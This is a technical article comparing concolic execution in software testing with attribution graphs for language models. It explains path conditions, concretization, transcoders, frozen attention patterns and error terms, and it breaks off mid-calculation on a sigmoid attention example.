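# Concolic execution of programs and attribution graphs of language models: what an explanation of one run says about other inputs

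## How concolic execution works, and what a language model computes on one prompt

Concolic execution is a technique for testing software. A tool runs a program on one concrete input and records the program's branching decisions as formulas over that input. It then changes the formulas and solves them to find an input that should send the program down a new path. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". Attribution graphs are much newer and come from the study of language models. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for a single prompt, which internal parts of the model influenced which others as it produced its output.

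Concolic execution and attribution graphs both explain a single run in simpler terms, which raises the question of which other inputs the explanation holds for. Software testers have worked on their version of this question for about two decades. They have precise definitions of the ways such an explanation can fail and a way to catch most failures with little effort, so we start with concolic execution.

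### Paths and path conditions

A branch is a point in a program where the next instruction depends on a test, such as an "if" statement or the check at the top of a loop. The path of a run is the sequence of instructions it executes, which is determined by which way each branch goes. Two inputs with very different values follow the same path if every branch goes the same way for both.

Symbolic execution, which dates from the mid-1970s, runs a program with symbols in place of input values, so the results are formulas over the inputs. If x starts out as the symbol α and the program sets y to 2x + 1, the tool stores the expression 2α + 1, called a symbolic value, for y. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes a symbolic store, which maps each variable to its current expression, and a separate formula, which collects the conditions that the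 branches so far have placed on the inputs. An assignment changes the store, and a branch adds a condition to the formula. Because the input is only a symbol, a purely symbolic tool has to follow both sides of the branch, one with the condition and one with its negation.

That growing formula is the path condition, the conjunction of branch conditions that an input must satisfy to follow a given path. A constraint solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. Given the path condition, it can produce a concrete input that satisfies it or report that none exists.

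A path condition is an unusual sort of explanation because it accounts for one run and also specifies which other inputs the account covers. Godefroid's *Higher-Order Test Generation* (2011) defines two properties that a path condition should have. It is *sound* if every input that satisfies it follows the path, and *complete* if every input that follows the path satisfies it. If it has both properties, the inputs that satisfy it are exactly those that take the same branches as the original.

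### The concolic loop

The concolic version lets a real run choose the path. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART* (2005), built it for programs in C, and the loop has kept the same shape since:

1. Run the program on some input, at random if nothing better is available.
2. Alongside the real run, keep a symbolic expression for every variable that depends on the input. At each branch, record the condition that held.
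3. Choose one recorded condition. Keep the conditions before it, negate the chosen one, and drop those after it.
4. Ask a solver for an input that satisfies the result.
5. Run the program on that input, check that the branches go as predicted, and start again from step 2.

The first example in the DART paper is a function of two integers that crashes when x differs from y and 2x equals x + 10. Only x = 10 satisfies the second condition, so a random 32-bit value of x has one chance in 2³² of satisfying it. DART began with x = 269167349 and y = 889801541. The run passed the first test and failed the second, and DART recorded x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10. It then negated the last condition, and the solver returned x = 10. The second run used this value with y unchanged, and crashed. The same procedure crashed 65% of about 600 functions in oSIP, a library for internet telephony.

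Godefroid states a theorem that if the path conditions and the solver are both sound and complete, the search exercises every path that any input can follow, each exactly once. A statement that has not run by the end of such a search therefore cannot run on any input.

Sen, Marinov and Agha, in *CUTE* (2005), coined the word "concolic" and extended the method to inputs made of pointers, such as linked lists. They credit Larson and Austin with first combining concrete and symbolic execution, though that earlier tool checked only whether some other input could cause an error along the same path. Much of the new work uses language models as part of concolic execution. Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Agentic Concolic Execution* (2026), used agents built on a model from early 2025 to write the conditions and solve them. On C and C++ programs, their system covered 115 to 233% more branches than conventional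 tools.

### A value that the solver cannot handle

The guarantee rarely applies in practice, because real programs compute things that solvers cannot reason about. A very small program with two integer inputs is enough to show the trouble:

```
z = x * x;
if (z + y > 20)
    if (y > x)
        ...
```

On x = 4 and y = 6, the program sets z to 16. Both tests succeed because z + y is 22, which exceeds 20, and y exceeds x. The exact path condition is x² + y > 20 and y > x.

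Suppose the solver handles only linear formulas, in which variables can be added together and multiplied by constants but not by each other. (The solver library used by both DART and CUTE had this limit.) Because x² is not linear, the tool uses concretization, which means replacing an expression the solver cannot handle with its value in the concrete run. The tool replaces x² with 16, and the first condition becomes 16 + y > 20, or y > 4.

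To explore the other side of the first branch, the tool negates this constraint to get y ≤ 4. The variable x no longer occurs in the formula, so the solver may return any value for it, such as x = 5 with y = 4. The tool predicts that the first test will fail on this input, but 5² + 4 is 29, so the test succeeds. This is called a divergence, meaning that a solver-generated input does not follow its predicted path.

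How a tool concretizes affects which inputs it mispredicts. DART, by Godefroid and colleagues, replaces the whole product, as above, but keeps the old value of any input that the solved formula does not mention. It would therefore leave x at 4 here and avoid the error. Sen and colleagues replaced only one of the two factors, which turns x² into 4x. The result still depends on x, but incorrectly, since x = 5 and y = 0 satisfy 4x + y ≤ 20 while the real sum is 25. The table compares these choices with a repair that adds the condition x = 4.

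| Treatment of x² | First condition, negated | A possible answer | Real x² + y | First test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | x² + y ≤ 20 | x = 2, y = 10 | 14 | Fails, as predicted |
| Product becomes 16 | y ≤ 4 | x = 5, y = 4 | 29 | Succeeds: divergence |
| One factor becomes 4 | 4x + y ≤ 20 | x = 5, y = 0 | 25 | Succeeds: divergence |
| Product becomes 16, and x = 4 | x = 4 and y ≤ 4 | x = 4, y = 3 | 19 | Fails, as predicted |

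The concretized formula, y > 4 and y > x, also describes the path it came from poorly. The input x = 0, y = 5 satisfies the formula but fails the first test, so the formula is not sound. The input x = −5, y = 0 passes both tests but violates y > 4, so the formula is not complete either. It is correct for the original run and for some other inputs, but it doesn't indicate which ones.

A wrong value leads to a wrong prediction only if the error is large enough, and in the right direction, to change which branch the program takes. Suppose the tool negates the second condition instead. It then looks for inputs with y > 4 and y ≤ x, which forces x to be at least 5, so the real x² is at least 25 and the first test must succeed. The prediction is therefore right for all of these inputs, even though the number 16 is wrong for every one of them.

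### Sound and unsound concretization

The repair in the table's last row is Godefroid's *sound concretization*. Whenever the tool replaces an expression with its observed value, it also adds a condition that fixes every input in that expression at its current value. He proves that the resulting path conditions are sound, provided the tool detects every place where its symbolic reasoning is imprecise. He calls ordinary concretization, which lacks these extra conditions, unsound.

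Including x = 4 in the formula makes the explanation sound, but limits it to inputs where x is 4. The tool also loses tests. To negate the second condition, it now has to find an input with x = 4, y > 4 and y ≤ x. No such input exists, so the tool gives up on a path that x = 5, y = 5 would have followed.

Godefroid says that sound concretization is not necessarily better than unsound concretization. In one of his examples, a program checks that x differs from hash(y), where "hash" is a scrambling function the solver cannot analyze, and then reaches an error if y = 10. The first run uses x = 33 and y = 42, and hash(42) is 567. Sound concretization fixes y at 42, so it can never try y = 10. Unsound concretization records only x ≠ 567 and y ≠ 10, negates the second condition, and very probably hits the error, because hash(10) is unlikely to equal x. He calls this a "good divergence". The test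 was worth running even though the formula did not justify the prediction. He also notes that sound concretization requires the tool to account for every source of imprecision, including the possible inputs and outputs of every library and operating-system function, whereas a programmer implementing the unsound kind can handle some instructions and ignore the rest.

The tool can also avoid freezing either the value or the input. It writes h(x) for the troublesome expression, treats h as an unknown function, and records the pairs it has observed, here h(4) = 16. It then looks for a way to choose inputs that works whatever h is. In the squaring program, it can make the first test fail by choosing x, finding h(x), and setting y to 20 − h(x). For x = 4 the recorded pair gives y = 4, and for another x one more run would supply h(x). No such method reaches the inner branch, which requires y ≤ x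 and h(x) + y > 20, because as long as h is unknown, h(x) could be hugely negative everywhere except at 4. Godefroid proves that this approach can generate a test wherever sound concretization can, and in some cases where it cannot. This advantage comes from keeping the dependence on x in the formula, even without knowing what the dependence is.

### How often predictions fail

Detecting a divergence takes little extra work, because the tool runs the program on the next input anyway and only has to compare the branches it predicted with the branches the program took. When DART finds a mismatch, it sets a flag and restarts the search from a new random input. Any crash the tool reports is real, however inaccurate the formula that led to it, because the program crashed when the tool ran it on that input.

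Reported divergence rates vary widely. Sen and colleagues observed that runs with CUTE almost always followed the predicted path, while a survey by Baldoni and colleagues cites divergence rates above 60% for SAGE, Microsoft's tool for whole applications. CUTE tested single units of C code, mostly data structures with simple arithmetic. SAGE tested large programs full of the type conversions, exceptions, symbolic pointers and outside calls that the survey lists as the usual causes of divergence. No general figure exists for how far an explanation of one run can be trusted on the next input, because that depends on how much the tool had to treat as fixed.

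### Code outside the tool's view

Calls to code that the tool cannot trace cause the same problem on a larger scale. A call to a compiled library or the operating system runs normally and returns a number, but the tool gets no formula for that number. Baldoni and colleagues use an example with an untraced function and three callers to show what can happen.

One caller ignores the function's result and tests a different input, y. This causes no problem because the tool has an exact condition on y. Another caller tests the result itself. The tool has no formula linking the result to the input, so it may find the other side of the branch only by chance. The last caller passes its variable x to a function that overwrites it with its absolute value, then tests whether x is negative. The tool has missed the overwriting, so it treats the test as a condition on the original input. It tries x = −1,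 the test goes the same way as before, and the tool cannot discover that no input will change the outcome.

This difficulty persists in Python, where Chen, Hong and Yu (2026) call it "symbolic downgrading" in *ConcoLixir*. A value that carries a formula into a library call comes out as a number without the formula, so the solver can't work on any later test of that value. *ConcoLixir* uses a language model to guess concrete inputs that get past a text-pattern check or a checksum, then runs the program on each guess using ordinary concolic execution. It accepts a guess only after this run, not on the strength of the model's reasoning. On 75 library functions, this method raised the share of lines covered by an average of 17 percentage points.

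### The number of paths

Even with perfect formulas, one path condition covers only one path, and programs have a great many. Twenty independent branches in a row allow 2²⁰ paths, more than a million. Loops make the problem worse. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery*, point out that each additional trip around a loop runs the same code but creates a new path with new conditions. They still rank this "path explosion" as the main obstacle to scaling the method.

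Early measurements show how quickly the number of paths can grow. Godefroid and colleagues ran DART on a 400-line implementation of a security protocol with a known flaw, allowing longer and longer sequences of messages. Exhausting the possibilities took 5 runs for one message, 85 for two, and 6,260 for three. With four messages, the tool found the attack after 328,459 runs and 18 minutes. *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* concludes that executing all feasible paths does not scale to large, realistic programs. In practice, testers explore some of the paths, choose the order carefully, and accept that the runs they explain leave most of the program's behavior unexplained.

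### What a transformer computes

A language model is also a program, and nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every layer of the transformer reads from the vector at each token position and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how probable each token is as the next one.

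Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of the original token's vector and each layer's contribution. To trace where an output came from, one can start by listing the terms of this sum. Explaining the terms is harder, because each layer's contribution depends on its input.

Two sorts of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, and a head at position *i* looks back over positions *j* up to and including its own and computes

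output at *i* = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (V rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, and V is a fixed matrix that the model learned in training. The numbers Aᵢⱼ, called the attention pattern, are weights that sum to one and set how much the head reads from each position. A head has two separate parts. The QK ("query" and "key") circuit determines where the head reads by comparing the vector at *i* with the vector at each *j* and producing a score for each pair. The OV ("output" and "value") circuit, which is the matrix V in the formula, determines what the head copies from the positions it reads.

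A function called softmax converts the scores into the pattern. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to one. For example, two positions with scores 2 and 0 get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Raising one score smoothly reduces the weights of all the other positions, with no threshold at which the head switches from one position to another.

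The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The classic function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. Many recent models use smoother curves of roughly the same shape.

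Before either sort of layer reads the stream, the model normalizes the vector, which means rescaling it to a standard size, typically by dividing by the root mean square of its entries. The divisor depends on every entry, so if one entry doubles, all the others become slightly smaller in the layer's input.

Individual units in an MLP layer are hard to interpret because one unit commonly responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train another network to re-express the model's activity using a much larger set of units, nearly all of which are zero on any given token. Each of these learned units is called a feature. A feature is meant to represent an interpretable property of the text, such as being in French or naming a city, but this is not guaranteed, because training rewards only sparse and accurate re-expression.

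### What a transformer has in place of a path

A standard transformer executes the same instructions for any two prompts of the same length, unless it routes tokens to different sub-networks. It has no "if" statement that checks whether the prompt mentions France, for example. If ReLU counts as ordinary arithmetic, the program has a single path, its path condition is trivially true, and one formula describes the model's output for every prompt of that length. Neither a person nor a linear solver can use that formula, because it nests exponentials and divisions through dozens of layers.

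ReLU can equally count as a branch, since it means "if the number is positive, keep it, otherwise return zero". Each run then has a path, which is the record of which units were on, and conditions on the input determine that path, much as in a C program.

Attention is harder to handle because the head's formula multiplies Aᵢⱼ by V rⱼ, and both factors depend on the prompt, just as both factors of x² depend on the input in the small program. An attribution graph keeps the attention weights at their observed values, so its predictions for other prompts can be wrong, as in the small program. Suppose a head gives weight 0.88 to a position from which it copies the value 5, so that the position contributes 4.4. On a second prompt the copied value is 10, but the two attention scores are swapped and the weight is 0.12. The old weight predicts a contribution of 8.8, while the model computes about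 1.2.

When a prediction about the C program is wrong, execution takes a different branch than predicted, and the tool can report the mismatch. A weight that changes from 0.88 to 0.80, or to 0.12, gives no such clear signal of failure, because the error is a matter of degree. Whoever uses the explanation has to decide how much error to tolerate.

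## How an attribution graph is built for one prompt

The usual method for building attribution graphs comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The team developed it at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model. One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG".

To explain this output, the researchers first replaced the model's MLP layers with more readable substitutes. The resulting model runs on any prompt but often predicts the wrong token. They then corrected and froze it for the acronym prompt alone, so that it gave the right output with simpler arithmetic, and computed the graph from this version.

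### Replacing the MLP layers

A transcoder is a sparse substitute for a model's MLP layers, trained to reproduce their outputs from their inputs. It resembles a very wide MLP layer whose units are called features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what the feature responds to, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

If x(k) is the residual stream at layer k and one token position, the feature activations there are

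a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) · x(k))

Each row of the matrix W_enc(k) is one feature's encoder vector. The dot product of that row with the residual stream is the feature's preactivation. JumpReLU leaves the preactivation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature during training, and otherwise returns zero. With a threshold of 2, a preactivation of 3.2 stays 3.2, and one of 1.9 becomes 0.

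Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. The reconstructed MLP output at layer m adds up what all the features so far have written to it:

ŷ(m) = Σₖ W_dec(k→m) · a(k), for k from 1 to m

Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(m) and the real MLP output, plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%.

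Transcoders that write to several layers produce shorter graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1, and the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it describes the original model less accurately if that model passes the information along in stages.

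### A model that is exact on one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's output. Its attention layers still compute their own patterns, so it accepts any prompt. The largest version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with at least 80% confidence, so the 50% figure is for relatively hard cases. The two models disagree partly because errors compound. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

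A model that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model once on the prompt and store three things:

- the attention pattern of every head;
- the normalization denominators, which are the numbers the model divides by when it rescales a vector;
- the error terms, which are the differences between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's reconstructions, at every layer and position.

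The local model uses the stored patterns and denominators as constants and adds the error terms back to the reconstructions. Every activation and output score then matches the original model's on that prompt.

This match follows from the construction, so it is not evidence that the features are good. A transcoder with no active features would match just as well, because the error terms would contain every MLP output in full. The match also holds only for this prompt, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, because the error terms are specific to it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

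An error term is like the number 16 that replaced x² in the small C program. It is correct for the run that produced it, but it comes with no formula for how it would change on another input.

### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of node.

| Node | There is one for each | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | token in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | active feature at a token position | Yes | Yes |
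| Error | error term | No | Yes |
| Output | likely next token | Yes | No |

An embedding is the vector with which a token enters the model. An edge from a source feature s to a target t measures how much s contributed directly to t on this prompt:

edge(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activation of s. The other factor, the virtual weight, is the amount by which t's preactivation would rise for each unit of extra activation in s, with everything frozen. In full, it is

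w(s→t) = Σₖ d(s,k)ᵀ · J(k→t) · eₜ

The vector d(s,k) is what s writes into layer k, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads the stream. J is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a change in the residual stream at layer k and the source's position would affect the stream where t reads it.

This Jacobian deliberately omits some derivatives. Ameisen and colleagues use an operation called stop-gradient, which treats a chosen quantity as a constant during differentiation. They apply it to the frozen quantities (the attention patterns and normalization denominators) and to the MLP outputs. Stopping gradients at the MLP outputs limits each edge to direct effects, so if s affects t through another feature, that influence appears as two separate edges.

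Freezing an attention pattern drops one term from the derivative of a head's output. The output is a product A · v, where A is the attention weight and v is the copied value, and both depend on the input. By the product rule, the true derivative is A · v′ + A′ · v. A stop-gradient on A treats A as a constant, so only A · v′ remains.

The concolic tool CUTE did the same thing when it froze one factor of x² at 4 and got 4x. Both expressions equal 16 at x = 4, but the slope of x² there is 8, while the slope of 4x is 4. Similarly, a frozen head gives the right output on the studied prompt, but its predicted response to even a very small change can be wrong.

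### Following the attention heads

The Jacobian J is also a sum over all the routes by which information can travel from source to target. (Ameisen and colleagues call these routes paths, but they are unrelated to a program's execution paths.) At each layer, a route either stays at its token position, which leaves the vector unchanged, or moves to a later position through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and its OV matrix V. The contribution of a route is the product of its steps. A frozen normalization only rescales the result by a constant.

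Suppose a feature s has an activation of 3 on the word "Digital", and two heads carry information from that word to the last position, where a feature t reads it. The first head has an attention weight of 0.6, and what it copies from s matches t's encoder vector with a strength of 2. The second head has an attention weight of 0.1 and a strength of −1. The virtual weight is 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.1, so the edge from s to t is 3 × 1.1 = 3.3.

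Because everything between features is now linear, the incoming edges of a feature add up exactly to its preactivation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the identity as

hₜ = Σₛ edge(s→t)

where hₜ is the preactivation of t. (Transcoders whose encoders include a constant term need that constant added.) If the other edges into t in the example sum to −0.1, then hₜ is 3.2.

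In practice, one backward pass through the model, the standard procedure for computing derivatives, gives all the edges into one target without listing the routes. The computation needed for a whole graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

### The threshold that remains

One nonlinearity remains, the threshold on each feature. The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, but the feature passes on its activation, which is zero when the preactivation is below the threshold. If the threshold of t is 2 and the activation of s is halved from 3 to 1.5, the edge from s to t falls to 1.65 and the preactivation of t falls to 1.55. That is below the threshold, so t becomes inactive and contributes nothing downstream.

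Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that, in their graphs, the direct effect of one active feature on the next is linear, but an effect that passes through intermediate features may not be. These indirect effects are also linear if the set of active features stays the same. Under that assumption, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) describe the local model in *DifFRACT* as an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

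The set of active features is like the set of branches in a program's path. However, a concolic tool records a condition whether a test succeeds or fails, while an attribution graph normally includes only the features that were active, which can hide the important step. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known names suppress "can't answer" features when the model recognizes the name in a question. An ordinary graph of the correct answer omits the suppressed features, so a researcher has to suspect their role and add them by hand.

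### Pruning, and how much the errors contribute

About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by estimating how much each node influences the output along every chain of edges. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If M is the resulting matrix, M² covers chains of two edges, M³ chains of three, and so on. The total has a simple closed form:

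M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth as many nodes and a five-hundredth as many edges, at the price of explaining roughly 20% less of the behavior. That 20% is a share of influence calculated inside the graph, and says nothing directly about how the original model would behave without the missing parts.

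A higher pruning threshold keeps more of the influence but leaves a larger graph. On another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", keeping 95% of the influence took 236 nodes, the default of 80% took 55, and 70% took 27. After pruning, the remaining edges no longer add up exactly to each preactivation. Mazur and colleagues partly address this by moving the contributions of features they did not trace into extra error nodes, which keeps the sum nearly intact at that stage.

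The same influence calculation gives two scores for how much of an explanation depends on the uninterpreted error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

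For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Error can enter at each step, so longer chains accumulate more of it. If every node took 80% of its input from non-error nodes, only about 51% of the influence would be free of error after three steps back.

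A graph can have a high replacement score and still be hard to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the model's own MLP units as nodes. When all of them are included, the replacement score is 1.0 because nothing needs reconstructing, but the units respond to several unrelated things.

### The acronym graph

The graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" contains three main chains, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In each chain, features that respond to the word activate features at the last position that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. These lead to features that promote "DAG", which lead to the output. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which passes through attention heads but no other features. Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym or to an N at the start of one, also raise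 the score of "DAG".

This description is a simplification made by hand. Three separate features are active on "Digital" and respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them into one group, which they call a supernode, because all three promote the same later features and only the initial D matters here. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes before such grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to automate the labeling and grouping, though its grouping method still ignores each feature's layer and token.

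The word "National" hardly appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by influencing attention patterns, for instance by helping heads at the last position attend to the right words. Those patterns are held fixed in the graph, so it has no edge for this influence. Another possible reason is that the N is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to produce it. The graph alone can't show which explanation is right, because a word that only steers attention and a word that does nothing would both show almost no influence.

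Because of that gap, an edge from "Digital" to a "D" feature includes the information that attention heads moved, but not why they moved it. Finding the reason requires a separate analysis of the QK circuits. To check that the chains exist in the original model, researchers suppress features and measure what changes. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the acronym and got mostly the expected results.

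### Where the freezing step came from

Researchers were freezing attention patterns well before attribution graphs existed. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) split each attention head into its QK and OV circuits. This let them study what a transformer computes given its attention patterns separately from why it has those patterns. The first question is much easier because a head's output is linear in what it reads once the pattern is fixed. They developed this approach mostly for attention-only models.

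MLP layers were the main obstacle to using the idea on complete models. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) got around this by training transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. For two features at the same token position, they calculated the earlier-layer feature's contribution to the later one as its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Only the activation changes with the prompt. The dot product is fixed by the trained weights, so later work tries to build more general explanations from it.

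Contributions that pass through attention cannot be split as cleanly, because each one also includes an attention weight that depends on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues held these weights fixed and acknowledged that this hides how features affect which positions a head attends to. They justified the choice by how much can be learned from the OV circuit alone. For normalization, they multiplied by a constant, estimated by comparing the size of the vector before and after the step.

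In the same year, Ge and colleagues built similar graphs for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Ameisen and colleagues describe their core procedure as essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues. The additions by Ameisen and colleagues include cross-layer features, error nodes, and pruning by influence over the whole graph.

### The method in 2026

Anyone can now compute these graphs for a range of open models with circuit-tracer, a free library that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) names as the reference implementation. The website Neuronpedia displays graphs for selected models. Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer on five models of the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Computing a graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest.

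Hanna and Ameisen gave the 14-billion-parameter model a prompt that ended "Someone who handles financial records is". The model outputs "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" are active before the model outputs the article, and they feed into features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen describe the edge values as exact, given the attention patterns and normalization denominators.

Training a cross-layer transcoder used to be the hard part for researchers outside the large companies. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library for training them and trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* reached 0.617 and 0.902, respectively. The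 two projects did not use a common set of models and prompts, so these scores don't show which did better.

Yang and colleagues extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, which takes images as well as text, by adding nodes for the image. Their transcoders keep only the 48 largest activations at each position and set the rest to zero. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the strength of the other features, and the effective threshold varies between inputs.

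Mazur and colleagues traced features in FLUX.1, a model that generates an image by removing noise in several steps. A graph explains one feature at one position and step, starts with around 10,000 nodes, and takes about 40 minutes on one H100. FLUX.1's normalization subtracts a vector's mean before rescaling the vector. Because subtracting the mean is linear, they let the local model recompute the mean and freeze only the denominator.

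All of these projects still freeze the attention patterns. Draye and colleagues list attention first among their library's limitations and plan to add a way to trace it.

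## Mathematical analysis: the conditions under which a frozen graph holds

The comparison with concolic execution is exact for neural networks made only of linear steps and ReLU units. Such a network has one linear formula for each pattern of active units, and a set of inequalities describes the inputs that produce each pattern. Transformers differ from this simple case, but each difference resembles something concolic tools already handle.

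### A network with exact paths

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

On the input (3, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y is 3. Both units are on, which happens for exactly those inputs that satisfy the path condition

x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 3

For these inputs ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, so the output simplifies to

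y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 3) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 3

The input (4, 1) satisfies both inequalities, and the formula and the network both give 4. At (1.5, 1), x₁ + x₂ is 2.5, so h₂ turns off, and the formula gives 1.5 while the network gives 1.

In Godefroid's terms, this path condition is both sound and complete. Its nearer boundary, x₁ + x₂ = 3, is about 0.71 away from (3, 1), so the formula is exact for every input closer than that. Farther out, it may still be right by coincidence. At (0, 1), for example, both units are off and the network outputs 0, which is also the formula's value.

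Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, built a testing tool on this idea by translating each ReLU into an "if" statement. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, study the same regions as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. They give each polytope a code of ones and zeros that records which units are on. The code identifies both a region of inputs and a pathway through the layers, much as a program's path does.

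### What each part of a graph corresponds to

The correspondence in this table is an inference from how the two methods work. The papers on attribution graphs don't describe the graphs in terms of path conditions.

| Part of the local replacement model | Counterpart in concolic execution | Condition on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, decoder and OV matrices | Linear code | None needed |
| Active feature | Branch whose test succeeded | Preactivation above the threshold |
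| Inactive feature | Branch whose test failed | Preactivation at or below the threshold |
| Attention pattern | Factor replaced by its observed value | None recorded |
| Normalization denominator | Divisor replaced by its observed value | None recorded |
| Error term | Return value of untraced code | None recorded |

Feature thresholds are the closest match. Once the earlier features' states are fixed and everything else is frozen, a feature's preactivation is a linear function of the prompt's embeddings plus a constant, so its threshold gives one linear inequality, as in the small network. Mazur and colleagues assume a fixed set of active features, which is effectively a path condition.

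With the 10-million-feature transcoder, the condition includes about 10 million inequalities per token position, but the graph shows only the 88 or so that belong to active features. The rest matter just as much, because a feature that was inactive on the studied prompt may become active on another and change the output.

Crossing a transcoder's threshold is also more abrupt than crossing a ReLU's. In the small network, the formula's error is small just outside the region. For example, if x₁ + x₂ is 2.9, the formula is off by 0.1. But if the input to a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 2 falls even slightly below 2, the feature's activation drops from about 2 to zero.

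Frozen attention patterns and denominators match unsound concretization, because the researcher doesn't record which other prompts would produce the same values.

Error terms have no incoming edges, so they resemble numbers returned by a compiled library. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request whose spelling and capitals were scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the features behind the refusal back to the request. A concolic tool has the same problem when a program tests the result of an untraced call. The researcher has an advantage over the tool because the original MLP layers are available, so one more run on a new prompt gives the new error terms, just as one more run gives Godefroid another recorded value of an unknown function.

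If a second prompt of the same length satisfies every feature condition and has the same attention patterns, denominators and error terms, the unpruned graph's linear formula gives that prompt's output exactly. The proof goes layer by layer. If the formula gives the right residual stream up to some layer, all the constants in the next layer are right too, and so is what that layer adds. For a prompt of a different length, the attention patterns have a different shape, so the formula isn't defined. This corresponds to a program loop that runs a different number of times, which makes a different path.

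### An attention head with one number as input

A head with a single varying input shows what goes wrong when the attention changes. Suppose the head reads from two positions. One has an attention score of x and copies the value x, and the other has a score of 0 and copies 0. Softmax gives the first position a weight of eˣ / (eˣ + 1), which is the sigmoid function σ(x), so the head outputs

f(x) = σ(x) · x

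A later feature takes this output as its input and has a threshold of 1. On the studied prompt, x is 2 and the weight is 0.881, so the output is 1.762 and the feature is on.

Freezing the weight turns the head into 0.881x, which has a slope of 0.881. The true slope at x = 2 includes the effect of x on the weight:

f′(2) = σ(2) + 2 · σ(2) · (1 − σ(2)) = 0.881 + 0.210 = 1.091

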